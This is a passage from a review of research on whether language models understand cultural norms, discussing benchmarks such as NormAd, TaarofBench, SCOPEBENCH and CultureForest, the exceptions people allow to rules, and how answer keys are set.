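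Asking a small model to write out its reasons first reduced the confusion. For one of Google's small Gemma models, the difference fell from 56 points to 15. GPT-5.6 Luna distinguished the two questions without this help. Singh and colleagues tested only two frontier models, so they don't claim to know whether size, training or something else is responsible. The result is still a good reason not to assume that large models make the same mistakes about norms as small ones.

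### Published rules and unstated ones

One Gemini model almost always judges etiquette correctly from a country's name, while another has a pattern score of only 0.33 on everyday norms, most likely because the two tests cover different kinds of norm. *NormAd* takes its norms from a published guide, so all of them are explicit, and a model may have read that guide or others like it. Hardly anyone has published a rule about how acceptable it is to laugh in a Polish library compared with a Greek one, even though people in each country know what is acceptable there.

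The tests differ in other ways too. *NormAd* requires only a yes or no answer, and a model can judge some of its stories, such as the one about the guest who thanks her host, without knowing anything about the country. A high score on conformity therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used the country's name. A better test would use only stories whose right answer changes from one country to another, such as the one about Michael's empty plate.

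### Scores that change with the wording

Researchers running any such test also have to show that the results don't depend on how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from opinion surveys to five models from 2024 and early 2025. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an option instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the question format for a cultural leaning.

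Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from a particular country would. Even with a prompt they had optimised for this, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, by almost twice as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. People in another country would have been a better guide to opinion in Nigeria than a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

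The answer options can matter just as much. An earlier study forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. When Khan and colleagues added "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

These experiments tested values and opinions on models that are now old, and Khan and colleagues don't think the results invalidate all such evaluations. The 90-society study is less vulnerable to this criticism. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of it with a direct question about how appropriate the behaviour was, and again with a scale from 0 to 100. With every model and wording, the differences between societies were still too small, at 39 to 55 per cent of their real size, and the pattern scores stayed between 0.21 and 0.33.

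*NormAd* scores have been less stable, at least with older and smaller models. In *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as one of 36 kinds of person. The scores should not have changed, because whether Michael should leave some food uneaten in Egypt doesn't depend on who is answering. But Google's Gemma 2 got 58 per cent right as "a woman" and 54 per cent as "a man". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 56 per cent as "an able-bodied person" and 51 per cent as "a physically disabled person". The researchers interpret these differences as social bias because the more socially desirable persona often did better.

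The pattern is not consistent, however. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with a male persona than with a female one, contrary to the paper's title. Mistral 7B got only 17 per cent right without a persona, about half the score expected from guessing, and 42 per cent as "an engineer". That gain is very unlikely to reflect engineers' knowledge of table manners. The scores also include the "neither" stories, so a persona could raise or lower a model's score just by making it more willing to answer "neither".

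## Whether models see what a norm is for and when an exception applies

A model can describe a country's etiquette accurately and still fail to predict when people there would set it aside. To predict exceptions, it needs some representation of what a norm is for. Queue-jumping is a good test case because nearly everyone accepts the rule against it but allows exceptions.

### When people accept queue-jumping

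In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 301 people, recruited online in the United States, about 25 scenarios set in a deli, outside a bathroom and at airport security. In one deli scenario, a customer needs to replace a dropped spoon, and in another, a customer wants to buy another soda. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours. Participants said whether each person could go ahead without waiting. They also rated how much better or worse off this would leave the queue-jumper and the people waiting, and how much better or worse off everyone who came there would be if all those in the same situation did it.

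No simple rule fitted the answers. "Never jump the queue" would forbid every case. A slightly better rule is that people may go to the front if they don't want the main thing others are queueing for. This allows someone to jump the queue for a new spoon but not for a soda. But most people also accept that a diabetic who urgently needs sugar may buy food first, which this rule forbids. Support for queue-jumping varied by degrees across scenarios.

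The verdicts were most closely related to the rating about everyone in the same situation going to the front. That rating comes close to measuring whether an exception would defeat the purpose of a queue, which is roughly to serve people in an orderly way and treat their claims as equal. A deli could replace every dropped spoon immediately and still serve people in turn, but it would have no queue if everyone who wanted a soda went to the front.

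The study is less informative about how any one person decides. If half the participants accept an exception, all of them may have weighed the norm's purpose and found the case close, or half may have applied one simple rule and half another. The correlation also doesn't show whether the verdict or the belief about consequences came first, a problem Haidt raised about studies of abortion. The order in which participants gave ratings and verdicts made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered what they were asked to rate, but the result would be the same if the ratings had nothing to do with their verdicts.

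### What models could do in 2022

Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, used these scenarios and others to test whether language models could predict people's verdicts. Their 148 cases concern three rules. On the rule about queues, 88 per cent of people would let the diabetic go first, and 5 per cent would let the traveller with three hours to spare do so. On the rule against interfering with a neighbour's property, 3 per cent thought it acceptable for a man to break all his neighbour's windows for $100, but 87 per cent thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if a stranger would otherwise kill his son.

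The researchers made up the third rule, which bans "cannonballing" (jumping in with a big splash) at a summer camp's pool, and varied the reason for it. In some cases the splashes would ruin the children's art beside the pool, and in others the noise would distract the children making it. One girl is so small that she makes a big splash but never a loud sound. When the ban was there to protect the art, only 32 per cent of people let her jump. If it were there to prevent noise, there would be no reason to stop her.

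The models did badly. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses exceptions or allows too many. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 54, compared with 49 for random guessing. It was right in 64 per cent of cases, but always answering "no" would have been right in 61 per cent. In 98.5 per cent of its errors, it stuck to the rule where most people allowed an exception.

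Jin and colleagues then had the model answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, about what the rule was for, whether the act was compatible with that purpose, and who would gain or lose. This raised its F1 score to 64. The model did worst on the question about purpose, with an F1 score of 37, when guessing would have scored 42. In 79 per cent of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. For instance, it would forbid cannonballing even when there was no art class to disturb.

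These results are out of date, because models released since 2024 take account of a rule's purpose, at least when the prompt states it.

### A rule's wording against its purpose

The best evidence for this comes from Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, who ran five experiments on 13 models. Their method is to separate what a rule says from what it is for. Suppose a household bans shoes in its apartment to keep the floor clean. Four visitors arrive:

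| Visitor | Against the wording? | Against the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Wears dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Wears brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Is barefoot, with very dirty feet | No | Yes |
| Is barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |

The boots and the clean feet are easy cases because the rule's wording and its purpose lead to the same judgment. The other two visitors show whether a judgment depends on the wording or the purpose. Someone who went only by the wording would say that the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet don't, while someone who went only by the purpose would say the reverse. Earlier research found that people use both.

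In the first experiment, 115 people and four now-old models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) judged cases like these for four rules. The rules banned shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. The people and models rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the person "broke the rule". The rule's wording and its purpose both strongly affected the ratings from people and from every model.

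Whether someone broke a rule is a slightly different question from whether an exception applies. A host might agree that the visitor in new shoes broke the rule but not mind. The ratings may therefore understate how readily people, and perhaps models, make exceptions.

### New vignettes and an unexpected shift

Half the respondents read vignettes from a study published in 2023, which the models might have memorised along with people's answers. The other half read new vignettes, which the researchers wrote after the cut-off dates of the models' training data. Wording and purpose affected the models' ratings of the new vignettes too, so recall of the published ones can't explain the result.

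Nunes and colleagues had tried to make the old and new vignettes equivalent, and had publicly registered the prediction that people would rely on wording equally in both. But breaking the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old vignettes and only 2.78 in the new ones. All four models shifted in the same direction. The researchers don't know what in the new vignettes caused this, but they argue that the models must have responded to the same subtle difference as people did.

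This would be a striking coincidence if the models were only matching words, but it is not strong evidence that they were doing more. The human shift was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). The models also gave more weight to purpose in the new vignettes, a change that was not significant in people. Because the models might have read the old vignettes but not the new ones, memory could explain part of their shift.

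In the second experiment, four newer and mostly smaller models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3) all agreed with people more closely on the new vignettes than on the old ones. This is harder to explain by memory, because a model that relied on recall should have done better on the old ones. The new vignettes were online by then, so some of these models may have seen them, but the old ones had been available for longer. The researchers also varied the instructions and reversed the scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". The correlation between the models' average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.77.

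The models may have learned the exceptions from their training text, and the new vignettes can't rule this out. The researchers matched each new vignette to an old one, so a blind man's guide dog became a disabled man's service dog, and a naughty pet monkey became a squawking parrot. A model trained on many statements that assistance dogs may go where pets may not would get the new case right without relying on the reason the restaurant bans dogs. Vehicles in parks may also be a familiar case, since legal philosophers have argued about them since H. L. A. Hart used the example in 1958. A more demanding test would need exceptions as unfamiliar as the gift of an ice-cream cake.

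### Time pressure and reasoning effort

People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to a rule's purpose, and less to its wording, than people who must wait 15 seconds before answering. One explanation is that waiting allows people to suppress an immediate moral reaction. In the next two experiments, Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. This didn't change how long the models had, since they answered with a single number either way. The researchers reasoned that a competent model should ignore the instruction, while one that reproduced published findings should copy the human pattern.

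The time limit had no effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified acts like wearing new shoes as breaking the rule 54 per cent of the time when told to hurry and 70 per cent when told to wait, which is similar to the human pattern. Claude 3 Opus shifted the same way on those acts, but it shifted in the opposite direction from people on acts like walking in with dirty feet. Of the four newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the human pattern, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 didn't. These effects often disappeared when the researchers changed the instructions, but the effects of wording and purpose persisted.

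The researchers take the copying as a possible sign of memorisation in smaller models. But some of the prompts told the models that they were participants in a study, so a model that answered like a hurried participant may just have been role-playing. This test therefore doesn't separate memory from competence very well.

The last experiment varied how much five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reason before they answered. The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference for three of them. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to wording, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations. The researchers conclude that models, like people, mostly apply rules fluently, without reasoning step by step.

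That conclusion holds for familiar cases at most, because this experiment used only the published vignettes. It didn't include new exceptions, where longer reasoning should matter most if people and models both complete patterns. The researchers also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. Most of it relied on the rule's wording, even when only the purpose was at stake. The purpose seldom came up, though it clearly affected the verdicts. If this holds up in a larger sample, a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether the model used the reason behind a rule.

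### Agreement that hides disagreement

The models' answers also varied less than people's. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and the researchers tuned it for each model to match the spread of human answers as closely as possible. Even after this tuning, the models' ratings of the same case in the first experiment had average standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.70 points, compared with 1.16 for people's ratings. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Some models gave the same rating to a case every time.

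A model can therefore be right about the average opinion without showing the user that people are divided. Someone who asks whether new shoes are all right may get the same confident answer every time, even though local people would disagree with each other.

### Using a purpose and finding one

Every vignette in these experiments states the rule's purpose, so the experiments test whether a model can use a purpose it is given. They don't show whether it could work out the purpose itself.

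In ordinary life, people are rarely told what a norm is for. A guest who sees a row of shoes by the door may assume that his hosts want a clean floor, and walk in wearing trainers straight from the box. That exception would make sense if he were right about the purpose, but he will offend his hosts if they feel that even clean outdoor shoes don't belong in a home.

The queue scenarios come closer to testing whether models can discover a norm's purpose, since the examples Jin and colleagues give don't say what queues are for. But people have written so much about queues that a model may already have read about most of the exceptions. It would be better to give models the four visitors three times, once with the original purpose, once with no purpose, and once with a different one, such as sparing the neighbours downstairs from noise. The noise rule would allow dirty bare feet but not new shoes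 with hard heels. A model that changed its verdicts to suit each stated purpose would be using the reason. If it also matched the verdicts of the people who live there when the prompt gave no purpose, it would have found the reason, or at least learned what follows from it. Stating a purpose in the prompt also doesn't test what models learn when developers explain rules to them in training.

### Knowing whom a norm binds

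A norm can also fail to apply because the person doesn't belong to the group that holds it. In the audit of *NormAd*, leading models were fairly good at judging whether a rule in the prompt was relevant to a case, but the rules already came with a country. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know how widely a norm applies in *SCOPEBENCH*. They collected 2,348 norms that are each specific to one of 49 countries, such as not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice in China, and 975 that they regard as universal, such as the ban on torture.

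Of 21 models asked to label each norm, none labelled more than 8 per cent of the culture-specific norms as universal. The opposite error varied much more between models. GPT-4.1 labelled 70 per cent of the universal norms as culture-specific, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 per cent for Llama 4 Scout.

Part of this variation may come from the labels. The researchers count a norm as universal if it *ought* to bind everyone, and they drew many of these norms from human-rights treaties and standards of medical ethics. But the prompt defined a universal norm as one that applies across most human societies, which describes what people actually do. Another 156 universal norms came from Social Chemistry 101, a collection based partly on Reddit posts and an American advice column, and a model that called some of those culture-specific may have been right.

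The kind of error also depended on the question. When the researchers named one country at a time and asked whether a norm was specific to it, models almost never said yes for a universal norm, but some said yes to a wrong country for about a third of the local norms.

In the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote plausible but false statements about the norms, and each model said whether they were accurate. The table gives the share of answers that accepted the false statement or added further errors:

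| False statement | Range for all 21 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local norm binds everyone | 2–17% | 4% | 5% |
| A universal norm belongs to one culture | 44–87% | 52% | 48% |
| A local norm belongs to a neighbouring country | 41–71% | 53% | 51% |

Liang and colleagues call these answers "harmful" and conclude that no current model is reliable. But the leading models did well on the first row, which is the most relevant to where a norm stops applying. They seldom agreed that everyone in the world must follow one country's custom.

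The other two rows are harder to interpret. The statement that Kenyans consider it wrong to abandon a sick parent is misleading if it implies that other people don't mind, but a model that calls it accurate hasn't made much of a mistake. Neighbouring countries also share many customs, such as the one about unopened gifts in China and Taiwan. If a test lists that norm under China and a model accepts it for Taiwan, the test counts a correct answer as an error. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

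Models that were good at labelling norms were no better at rejecting the false statements (r = 0.09). Llama 3.1 70B labelled 98 per cent of norms correctly but accepted 74 per cent of the statements that presented a universal norm as local. It may be able to identify a norm as universal but fail to detect when a statement implies that the norm is local, or it may interpret the statements more charitably than the researchers intended.

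### How strictly a norm binds

People often feel free not to follow a norm even where it applies. A guest at an Indian family's table may know that she should wait for the host but start eating while the food is hot. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) examined how people and models handle such conflicts between a cultural norm and a personal preference. They gave 63 scenarios to 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate.

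People would have followed the norm in 66 per cent of cases set in their own country and 79 per cent of cases set in a distant one. They also agreed with one another least about their own country. This may be because people know from experience how much their own country's norms matter, but follow foreign norms to be safe.

Several models behaved more like the foreigner. When asked what it would do itself, GPT-5.4 Mini chose the personal preference in 14 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for people in the United States and up to 42 per cent for people in Brazil, the lowest and highest figures among the countries. The model's figure rose to 26 per cent when the prompt gave it a nationality, age and gender. Small Llama and Qwen models also favoured the norm more than people did. But a small OLMo model chose the personal preference far more often than people did, and its answers depended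 heavily on which option came first.

The researchers varied who wanted to ignore the norm in a much larger set of generated scenarios. Larger open models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, accepted ignoring it in 2 per cent of cases when only the person acting wanted to, and in 26 per cent when the other person wanted this too. The models therefore took account of the other person's wishes, but they still told people to follow the norm in about three-quarters of the cases where both wanted to ignore it. Many norms of courtesy exist to spare other people's feelings, and a host and guest who both want to start eating have little reason to wait. Some of the scenarios involved religious or family obligations, though, where two people's agreement may not be enough to justify an exception.

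The models' answers also depended little on how much was at stake. On average, the models allowed 24 per cent of trivial preferences, such as using whichever hand is free, and 24 per cent of those involving health, safety or privacy. People judging queues, by contrast, distinguished sharply between a diabetic who needs sugar and a customer who wants a sandwich. The comparison between trivial and serious preferences is loose because the researchers sorted them by keyword, and the serious ones may have come up more often in scenarios with stricter norms. Most of the models were also small.

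Borah and colleagues list some cases in which models were much stricter than people. In a scenario set on a bus in Argentina, 73 per cent of respondents would have kept their seat for comfort when courtesy called for offering it to someone, and none of the models would. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the mismatch, so the examples don't show how common it is. Also, none of the respondents came from Argentina.

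An example from Brazil is more informative because Brazilians judged it themselves. A friend further up a queue at a market waves someone forward, and the researchers describe the local norm as putting friendship before the order of the queue. Between 60 and 80 per cent of the Brazilians, depending on the version, thought most people would find it appropriate to go ahead, but no more than 20 per cent would have done so themselves. The models mostly chose to go ahead. Only a few Brazilians judged each version, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap between the two answers is large. A model that had learned only what counts as appropriate would advise a Brazilian to go ahead, though few of these Brazilians would.

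## Whether models understand what a practice means to its members

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may wave away the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." A visitor who thanks him and gets out has misunderstood, because the driver expects to be paid. His offer is an example of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer things they don't expect others to accept and turn down things they would be glad to have. The passenger should insist on paying, which lets the driver be generous while showing that she won't take advantage of him.

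*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene to introduce TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios. Taarof is a good test of whether a model knows what a practice means, because taking the words literally leads to the wrong answer. Always refusing is also wrong. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought everyone a traditional drink should try it. A guest who has already turned down chocolate several times should take a piece once the host says he won't take no for an answer.

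*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench covers only one narrow kind of interaction. The objection is fair when the benchmark is used to measure how well a model knows Persian culture, but it matters less when the question is whether a model understands what a practice means to its members.

### Polite replies that miss the point

Each scenario gives the place, the two people's roles, some background and what the first person says, and the model replies in character. Seven in ten scenarios call for taarof. The researchers took the expected responses from academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed them. GPT-4 then judged whether each reply met the expectation. For comparison, 33 people each answered 30 of the scenarios:

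| Respondents | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (usually raised abroad) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models (range) | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all date from 2024 and are now old. Where taarof was expected, they did no better than people with no Iranian background. Their replies were seldom rude. A politeness detection program classified 84 per cent of the replies from Llama 3 8B, a small model, as at least somewhat polite, but only 42 per cent met Persian expectations.

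The models did much better in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score on the scenarios that call for taarof rose from 37 to 69 per cent, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. Removing the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made almost no difference to the scores of the three larger models. They had apparently learned a good deal about taarof but followed their default culture in English, even in response to prompts that mentioned Iran. This supports the view that models can learn such a practice from text, and it means the English scores understate what the models had learned.

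Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 37 to 58 per cent. Sadr and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called Direct Preference Optimization. On 105 scenarios held back for testing, it went from 29 to 62 correct out of the 78 that called for taarof, and from 17 to 19 out of the 27 that didn't, so it hadn't just learned to refuse everything.

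The researchers conclude that training helps models internalise the principles behind taarof, but the training and test scenarios came from the same collection of about 30 types. Before training, for example, the model answered a compliment on a winning goal by saying how thrilled it was. Afterwards, it credited the team and praised the opponents. It may have learned why a footballer plays down his goal, or only that compliments call for modest replies.

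Some correct replies came with the wrong reason. In one scenario, a woman at a restaurant says it is her turn to pay. GPT-4o rightly insisted on paying, but explained that the man customarily covers the meal, although the prompt never said its character was a man. According to Sadr and colleagues, the expected response would be the same regardless of gender. Some non-Iranian participants made the same mistake, including one who answered "as a gentleman".

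### Knowing about a custom and recognising a breach

In *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026) try to separate memorised facts about Persian culture from reasoning about unstated norms. Their test, DivanBench, has 315 questions in three parts. One hundred test factual knowledge, such as which fruit people put on the table for Yalda night, the winter solstice. Another 53 test whether a model can identify what explains a situation or what should happen in it. The remaining 162 form pairs, in which someone follows a custom in one version and breaks it in the other. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters a room, and her younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats.

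The seven models, all small, correctly answered an average of 77 per cent of the factual questions and 55 per cent of the questions about situations. Sakhaeirad and colleagues take this as evidence that facts and social understanding are different kinds of knowledge, and that social understanding may require lived experience. But the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. In one situation, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the model must explain why. The expected answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. A model could memorise that fact too, though it is less well known than the fruit eaten on Yalda night.

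The pairs are more revealing because they show that six of the seven models accepted proper behaviour much more readily than they rejected breaches. Some models approved of the relatives both when they stood and when they stayed seated. The researchers also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Dorna2, a version further trained on Persian text. The extra training raised the share of proper acts the model accepted from 63 to 91 per cent, but lowered the share of breaches it rejected from 73 to 30 per cent.

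Most of that change came from Dorna2 answering yes more readily. Youden's J, which Singh and colleagues used in their audit of etiquette stories, corrects for this. It fell from 0.36 to 0.21, so Dorna2 was also somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of behaviour apart. The researchers suggest that Persian texts mostly mention customs approvingly, so a model learns to approve whenever a custom comes up. They didn't test this explanation, but it is a problem for the view that more text from a culture is enough to teach a model its norms.

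None of the seven models scored above 0.36, but they have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and leading models did better than small ones in the audit of etiquette stories.

### Values that people imply

People also convey what matters to them without saying so. In *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025) test whether models can infer these values from conversation. For their test, CQ-Bench, they drew opinions at random from international surveys and had GPT-4o mini write stories whose characters hold these opinions without stating them. For example, a character who believes that people bribe voters "very often" says of the rumours about voting that "sometimes it seems like it's just part of the landscape now."

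The test has three tasks. The model judges a character's attitude to a given statement, picks the values in a story from a list of 15, or names the values without a list. The first two scores are F1 scores. In the third, each value counts 1 if the model names it fully and 0.5 if it does so partly, with GPT-4o as the judge. Three people did the first two tasks on 25 stories:

| Respondents | Judging attitudes | Picking values from a list | Naming values |
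|---|---|---|---|
| Three people (average) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| o1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Many of the errors in judging attitudes were about degree, such as choosing "not often" when the answer was "not at all often". Once the researchers merged such options, the two DeepSeek models scored 0.84. Models did worst on religious values. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The human average is a rough guide because it comes from only three people, one of whom might get 80 per cent right and another 50.

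CQ-Bench shows that even these older models could often infer opinions that characters didn't state. It is weaker evidence about culture because the researchers assigned the opinions at random. The characters therefore belong to no particular community, and a reader can work out what they think without knowing any local practice. The taxi driver's passenger can't rely on that skill alone, since nothing the driver says indicates that he wants the money.

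### Concepts that may not translate

*Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand ideas central to a culture. Its test, SAGE, covers 210 core concepts with 4,530 questions in Chinese and Spanish. Some concepts have close equivalents across cultures, others have only partial ones, and a few have no real equivalent. The Chinese *yuan*, for example, is roughly the affinity that brings people together, which the Spanish *destino* (destiny) doesn't capture. The questions put the concepts into scenes such as a wedding or a discussion of a poem, usually without naming the concepts. About five in six questions are multiple-choice or true-or-false. The rest call for short answers, which the researchers score with expert-written rubrics.

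The best score without help was 0.41 out of 1, by GPT-4o in Chinese. When the prompt included a detailed explanation of how the cultures differ on the concept, GPT-4o's scores rose by almost 0.5. Guo and colleagues infer that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. But the explanation may have given away much of the answer.

The low scores are a poor guide to what current models understand. One small Llama model scored 0.04 in Chinese and 0.03 in Spanish, although guessing on the true-or-false questions alone would have earned about 0.10. Guo and colleagues counted missing answers as wrong, which may partly explain this. GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored nearly as high as GPT-4o, which is odd because it is a much weaker model. And some questions seem to reward tact. The researchers class asking someone what a symbol means in her culture as a low-risk reply, and a model could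 learn to prefer such replies without knowing what the symbols mean.

### Picking an explanation and giving one

A more direct test is to ask the same question with and without answer options. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) did this with 296 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces, and another is what lesson to draw from a proverb about how high a child hangs his bag. A native-speaking linguist graded the open answers to 59 of the questions.

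On those 59 questions, asked in English, Igbo or a mixture, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97 and 26 per cent. Most models explained the customs about as badly in English as in Igbo, so poor Igbo wasn't the main problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash explained them better in Igbo, much as models handled taarof better in Persian.

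The options may have made the first task too easy. In a question about a proverb on sharing food and other resources within the extended family, one wrong option is that people must divide everything into equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". Someone who had never heard of the Igbo could rule that out. Most of the models are also old or small. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and it fits the sceptics' prediction that models recognise explanations they can't produce.

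Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 for a verdict and a short explanation. They wanted to measure how "thick" the explanations were in Geertz's sense. GPT-5 graded 1,000 answers per model on each of four measures:

| Measure | What a good explanation does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | States every essential part of the norm | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Reflects the particular ethnic, religious or regional group | 0.39–0.58 |
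| Connotation | Interprets a symbol as members do | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connects the person, the situation and the norm | 0.30–0.81 |

Connotation comes closest to testing whether a model understands what a practice means to its members, and it was the measure most models did fairly well on. Coverage mainly tests whether a model can state the rule, which it could do without knowing why anyone cares about the rule.

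The low coverage scores probably also reflect a flaw in the questions, which come from *NormAd*. About 30 per cent of the stories in *NormAd* are paired with an irrelevant rule that a model can't guess. If Vo and Koyejo's sample had the same mix, a model could realistically score at most about 0.70. The best model's score of 0.55 would then mean that it stated the norm in almost four-fifths of the cases where it could have.

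Vo and Koyejo conclude that tests of verdicts alone overestimate models' understanding, though their results partly suggest the opposite. When the models also had to explain their verdicts, their average F1 score, which weighted each type of verdict equally, rose from 0.67 to 0.74. Writing out reasons seems to have helped them judge the cases, whatever the quality of the reasons.

### Right verdicts without the local norm

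A model can also judge an act correctly by general reasoning, without using the local norm. *CultureForest* (2026) has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, and each question combines three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In the easiest version, the model chooses among four actions, where one follows all three norms and each of the others breaks one. In a harder version, the model judges each action separately and must get all four right.

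The leading models all scored above 90 per cent on the easiest version but only 25 to 53 per cent on the harder one, where GPT-5.2 did best and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored above 50 per cent. Part of the drop occurs because a model must judge all four actions correctly. If it judges each action correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all four right with probability p⁴, so a score of 53 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent on single actions.

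To check each model's knowledge of the norms, the researchers also asked it whether each norm was true and whether its opposite was true. Models did better on questions where they passed this check for at least two of the three norms. Yet GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy despite passing the check on fewer norms than any other leading model, and models often answered correctly even when they had failed it on most of the norms.

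In one such case, friends and acquaintances meet at a café in Kyiv. Olena asks Maksym how things are with him. He suggests that everyone greet each other in a particular order, tells her his name and talks about his week. The expected verdict is that this is inappropriate, because Ukrainians have no custom about whom to greet first. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the right verdict, but its reasoning didn't include the lack of a custom. Its reasons were that imposing an order on a relaxed group would be awkward, and that Maksym didn't need to introduce himself because Olena had already met him. The story itself describes people greeting each other in no clear order. The second objection conflicts with the answer key, in which giving one's first name is the proper local custom.

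In another case, a foreign businessperson in Nepal asks for a lower price after the senior manager has formally confirmed the deal. Claude Sonnet 4 objected that this was bad faith and would make the manager lose face. The relevant norm is not to keep bargaining after both sides have agreed. Few business partners anywhere would welcome further bargaining at that point, so a correct answer reveals little about whether the model has learned anything specific to Nepal.

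These cases are a variant of the facsimile problem, except that the models may have been reasoning well instead of repeating text. A sensible traveller would also rely on general reasoning where a local norm has a widely shared purpose, but it fails where the local meaning differs from what an outsider would expect. Reasoning from common courtesy gives the right answer about the deal in Nepal, but it would wrongly lead the passenger in Iran to accept the free ride. A test of what models know about meaning therefore needs more cases like the taxi and fewer like the café.

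### Who decides what a practice means

These tests differ in how they determine the correct answers. CQ-Bench assigned values at random, and SAGE relied on four scholars. *CultureForest* took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, a guide written largely for outsiders, so a model that has learned to sound like a guidebook has an advantage.

Even answers from members of a culture may not reflect what other members think. Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote DivanBench from their own experience of Iranian society. They acknowledge that it may underrepresent differences between regions, classes and generations, and they didn't measure whether other Iranians agreed with their answers. They describe taarof as a ritual in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. In TaarofBench, the expectation is often only that a person should decline at first. A guest who accepted the second offer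 would therefore break the rule in DivanBench but could meet the expectation in TaarofBench.

Native speakers' scores on TaarofBench also show that one expected answer is not always enough. They missed it in 18 per cent of the cases that called for taarof. Some may have answered carelessly, but Iranians may also disagree about how much ceremony a friend or colleague deserves. The finding about gender is similarly uncertain. Sadr and colleagues treat "the man should pay" as a stereotype, but they also cite research suggesting that Iranians use more taarof with women. They leave open whether the models distort Iranian expectations or reflect them.

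A common solution is to keep only the questions on which members agree. Uzor and colleagues changed or removed any item their native speakers couldn't agree on. This produces a reliable answer key, but it leaves out practices whose meaning members dispute, so the test doesn't penalize a model for presenting one side's interpretation as everyone's.

Some researchers would change what the tests reward. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes assessing how well a model supports an interpretation, whether it keeps plausible alternatives open and how it responds to informed criticism. *Computational Hermeneutics* (2026) would assess how and why a response is appropriate in its cultural setting, not only whether it is correct. Both proposals suit disputed practices, but an eloquent model could do well on them with an interpretation that no member holds.

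Researchers could guard against that by asking what a practice's meaning implies in particular situations. How would the driver feel if the passenger thanked him and left? Would it be different if he were her uncle, or if he had already refused the money five times? Many Iranians could answer such questions without a theory of taarof. Researchers could compare the model's answers with the full range of theirs, and ask the model to predict where Iranians would disagree.

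### When models grade the answers

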